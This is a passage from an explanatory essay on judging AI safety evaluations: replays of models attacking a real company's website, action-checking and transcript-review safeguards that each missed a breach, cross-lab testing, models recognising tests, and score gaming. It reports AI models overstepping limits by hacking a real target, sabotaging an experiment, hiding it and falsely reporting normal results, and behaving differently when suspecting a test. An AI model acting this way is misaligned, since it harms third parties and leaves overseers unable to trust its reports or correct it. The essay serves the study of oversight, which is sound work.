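Replays are most useful for judging a practice when researchers change one thing at a time. Anthropic restarted Opus 4.7 from moments during its attack on the real company that shared a fictional target's name, and varied what the model saw:

- With nothing changed, it acted against the company's site in about 69% of replays.
- With a registration record showing that the company had existed for years, it did so in 67%.
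- With a notice on the site that access was forbidden, it did so in 23%, and nearly always only read pages.
- With an explicit prohibition from the people running the test, it never did.

A clear statement of what was allowed worked much better for Opus 4.7 than evidence that the target was real. The model had already identified the company as real and assumed its own actions were permitted.

Anthropic also used the transcripts to compare two of its safeguards. The first, from its programming tool Claude Code, checks each action before the model takes it. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's. The second, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5's breach but caught the other two. Each safeguard failed on a different breach, so a developer using both would have had a good chance of catching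 all three. A developer that had tested them only on the Opus 4.7 breach might have decided that one was enough.

Training practices are harder to compare, because a developer can't afford to train hundreds of copies of a large model. Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5 with a version that had more exercises in accepting failure came close to a controlled trial. Both versions started from the same half-trained model, which scored about 5.2 on the ten-point scale of biased reasoning, and the one with more exercises improved further. But with only one model on each side, even a precise score from repeated testing can't show whether training a model again in the same way would produce the same result.

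### Letting a competitor run the test

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. The companies published the results in August.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. But the tests found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, in some cases giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

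A competitor testing a developer's model has good reason to look hard for faults, and the developer hasn't spent months adjusting the model to pass the competitor's tests. But the competitor also has a reason to exaggerate what it finds. Publishing the test transcripts would help, because the developer could then point out unfair questions.

The published results mostly concerned the models, so they can't show which company has better tests. To find out, each company could plant faults in a few models and give those models to the other to test. If OpenAI's tests found 15 of 20 planted faults and Anthropic's found 10 in the same models, Anthropic would know which tests to copy. Companies that had already copied each other's tests would gain less from the exchange, because they would tend to miss the same faults.

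### When a model recognises the test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than usual, or worse because it assumes nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's simulated hacking test, the models did severe harm only in runs where they had concluded that something was fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as a simulation. In the other 24%, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots. The model was right that no real people were involved, so it is hard to know what it would have done if it had thought the victims were real.

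In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this problem in another simulation. They ran 12 models 20 times each on a fictional research project at an AI company, with the model playing a character who had objected to a planned experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of its runs and hid what it had done in 11. In one run, it secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros and then reported that everything had gone normally.

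Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. If suspicion had been driving the sabotage, the difference should have been clearer, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a real effect. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it.

Ten of the models never secretly sabotaged the experiment, but with only 20 runs each, the true rate for any one of them could be as high as 14%. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking models by these results, because they developed the scenario mainly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Other models might have sabotaged the experiment in a different scenario.

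Researchers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by making the test more realistic. The simulated people in Anthropic's tests sometimes wrote like an AI, which could reveal that the situation wasn't real. Replays of real breaches are more realistic because most of what the model sees really happened. Researchers can also add or remove evidence that the situation is real and check whether the model's behaviour changes, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. A more capable model might still recognise the test, which is a good reason to keep monitoring models in real use too.

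### When people work towards the score

Once a score matters, people find ways to improve it that don't reduce harm. The operating-room staff whose records showed 89% of the checklist completed were presumably not trying to deceive anyone, but a hospital that judged safety by those records would have been badly misled. An AI developer could likewise improve its score without reducing harm by training its next model on the simulated hacking test. The rate of severe harm on the test might fall from 31% to zero even though the model had learned only to recognise that test.

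Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests away from the people who train the models. Anthropic's measurements of biased reasoning are more convincing because the company hadn't been tracking the problem closely before the breaches, so it can't have trained its newer models to do well on that measure. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still averaged about 1.7 and 1.6 on the ten-point scale, while most older models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9. Future scores will be less convincing, because engineers now know about the test.

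A second measure closer to the real harm also helps. A company running phishing exercises could track how quickly its staff report a suspicious email, since an early report lets the security team block the attacker. If fewer staff clicked on the test emails but reports came in more slowly, the company would have reason to doubt that it had become safer.

### Copying a flawed test

Companies copy tests from each other as they do other safety practices, and they can copy a flawed test just as easily as a good one. Before the breaches, Anthropic had never tried a hacking test that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. A competitor that copied all of Anthropic's tests in the spring of 2026 would have had the same gap, and each company might have taken the other's clean results as confirmation of its own.

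Shared software makes developers more likely to have the same flaws in their tests. Lynch and colleagues ran their simulations with Petri, a free tool from Anthropic that has one AI play the people and computers around the model under test. If Petri's simulated people are unconvincing, every developer that uses it will have that problem. But anyone can inspect and improve a public tool, and a small company that can't build its own would otherwise have no test.

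A company that wants to copy a competitor's audit can best protect itself by first trying the audit on models with known faults, such as the 56 that Sheshadri and colleagues have released. If the audit misses most of the faults, the company can find out in days, before it relies on the audit for its own model.
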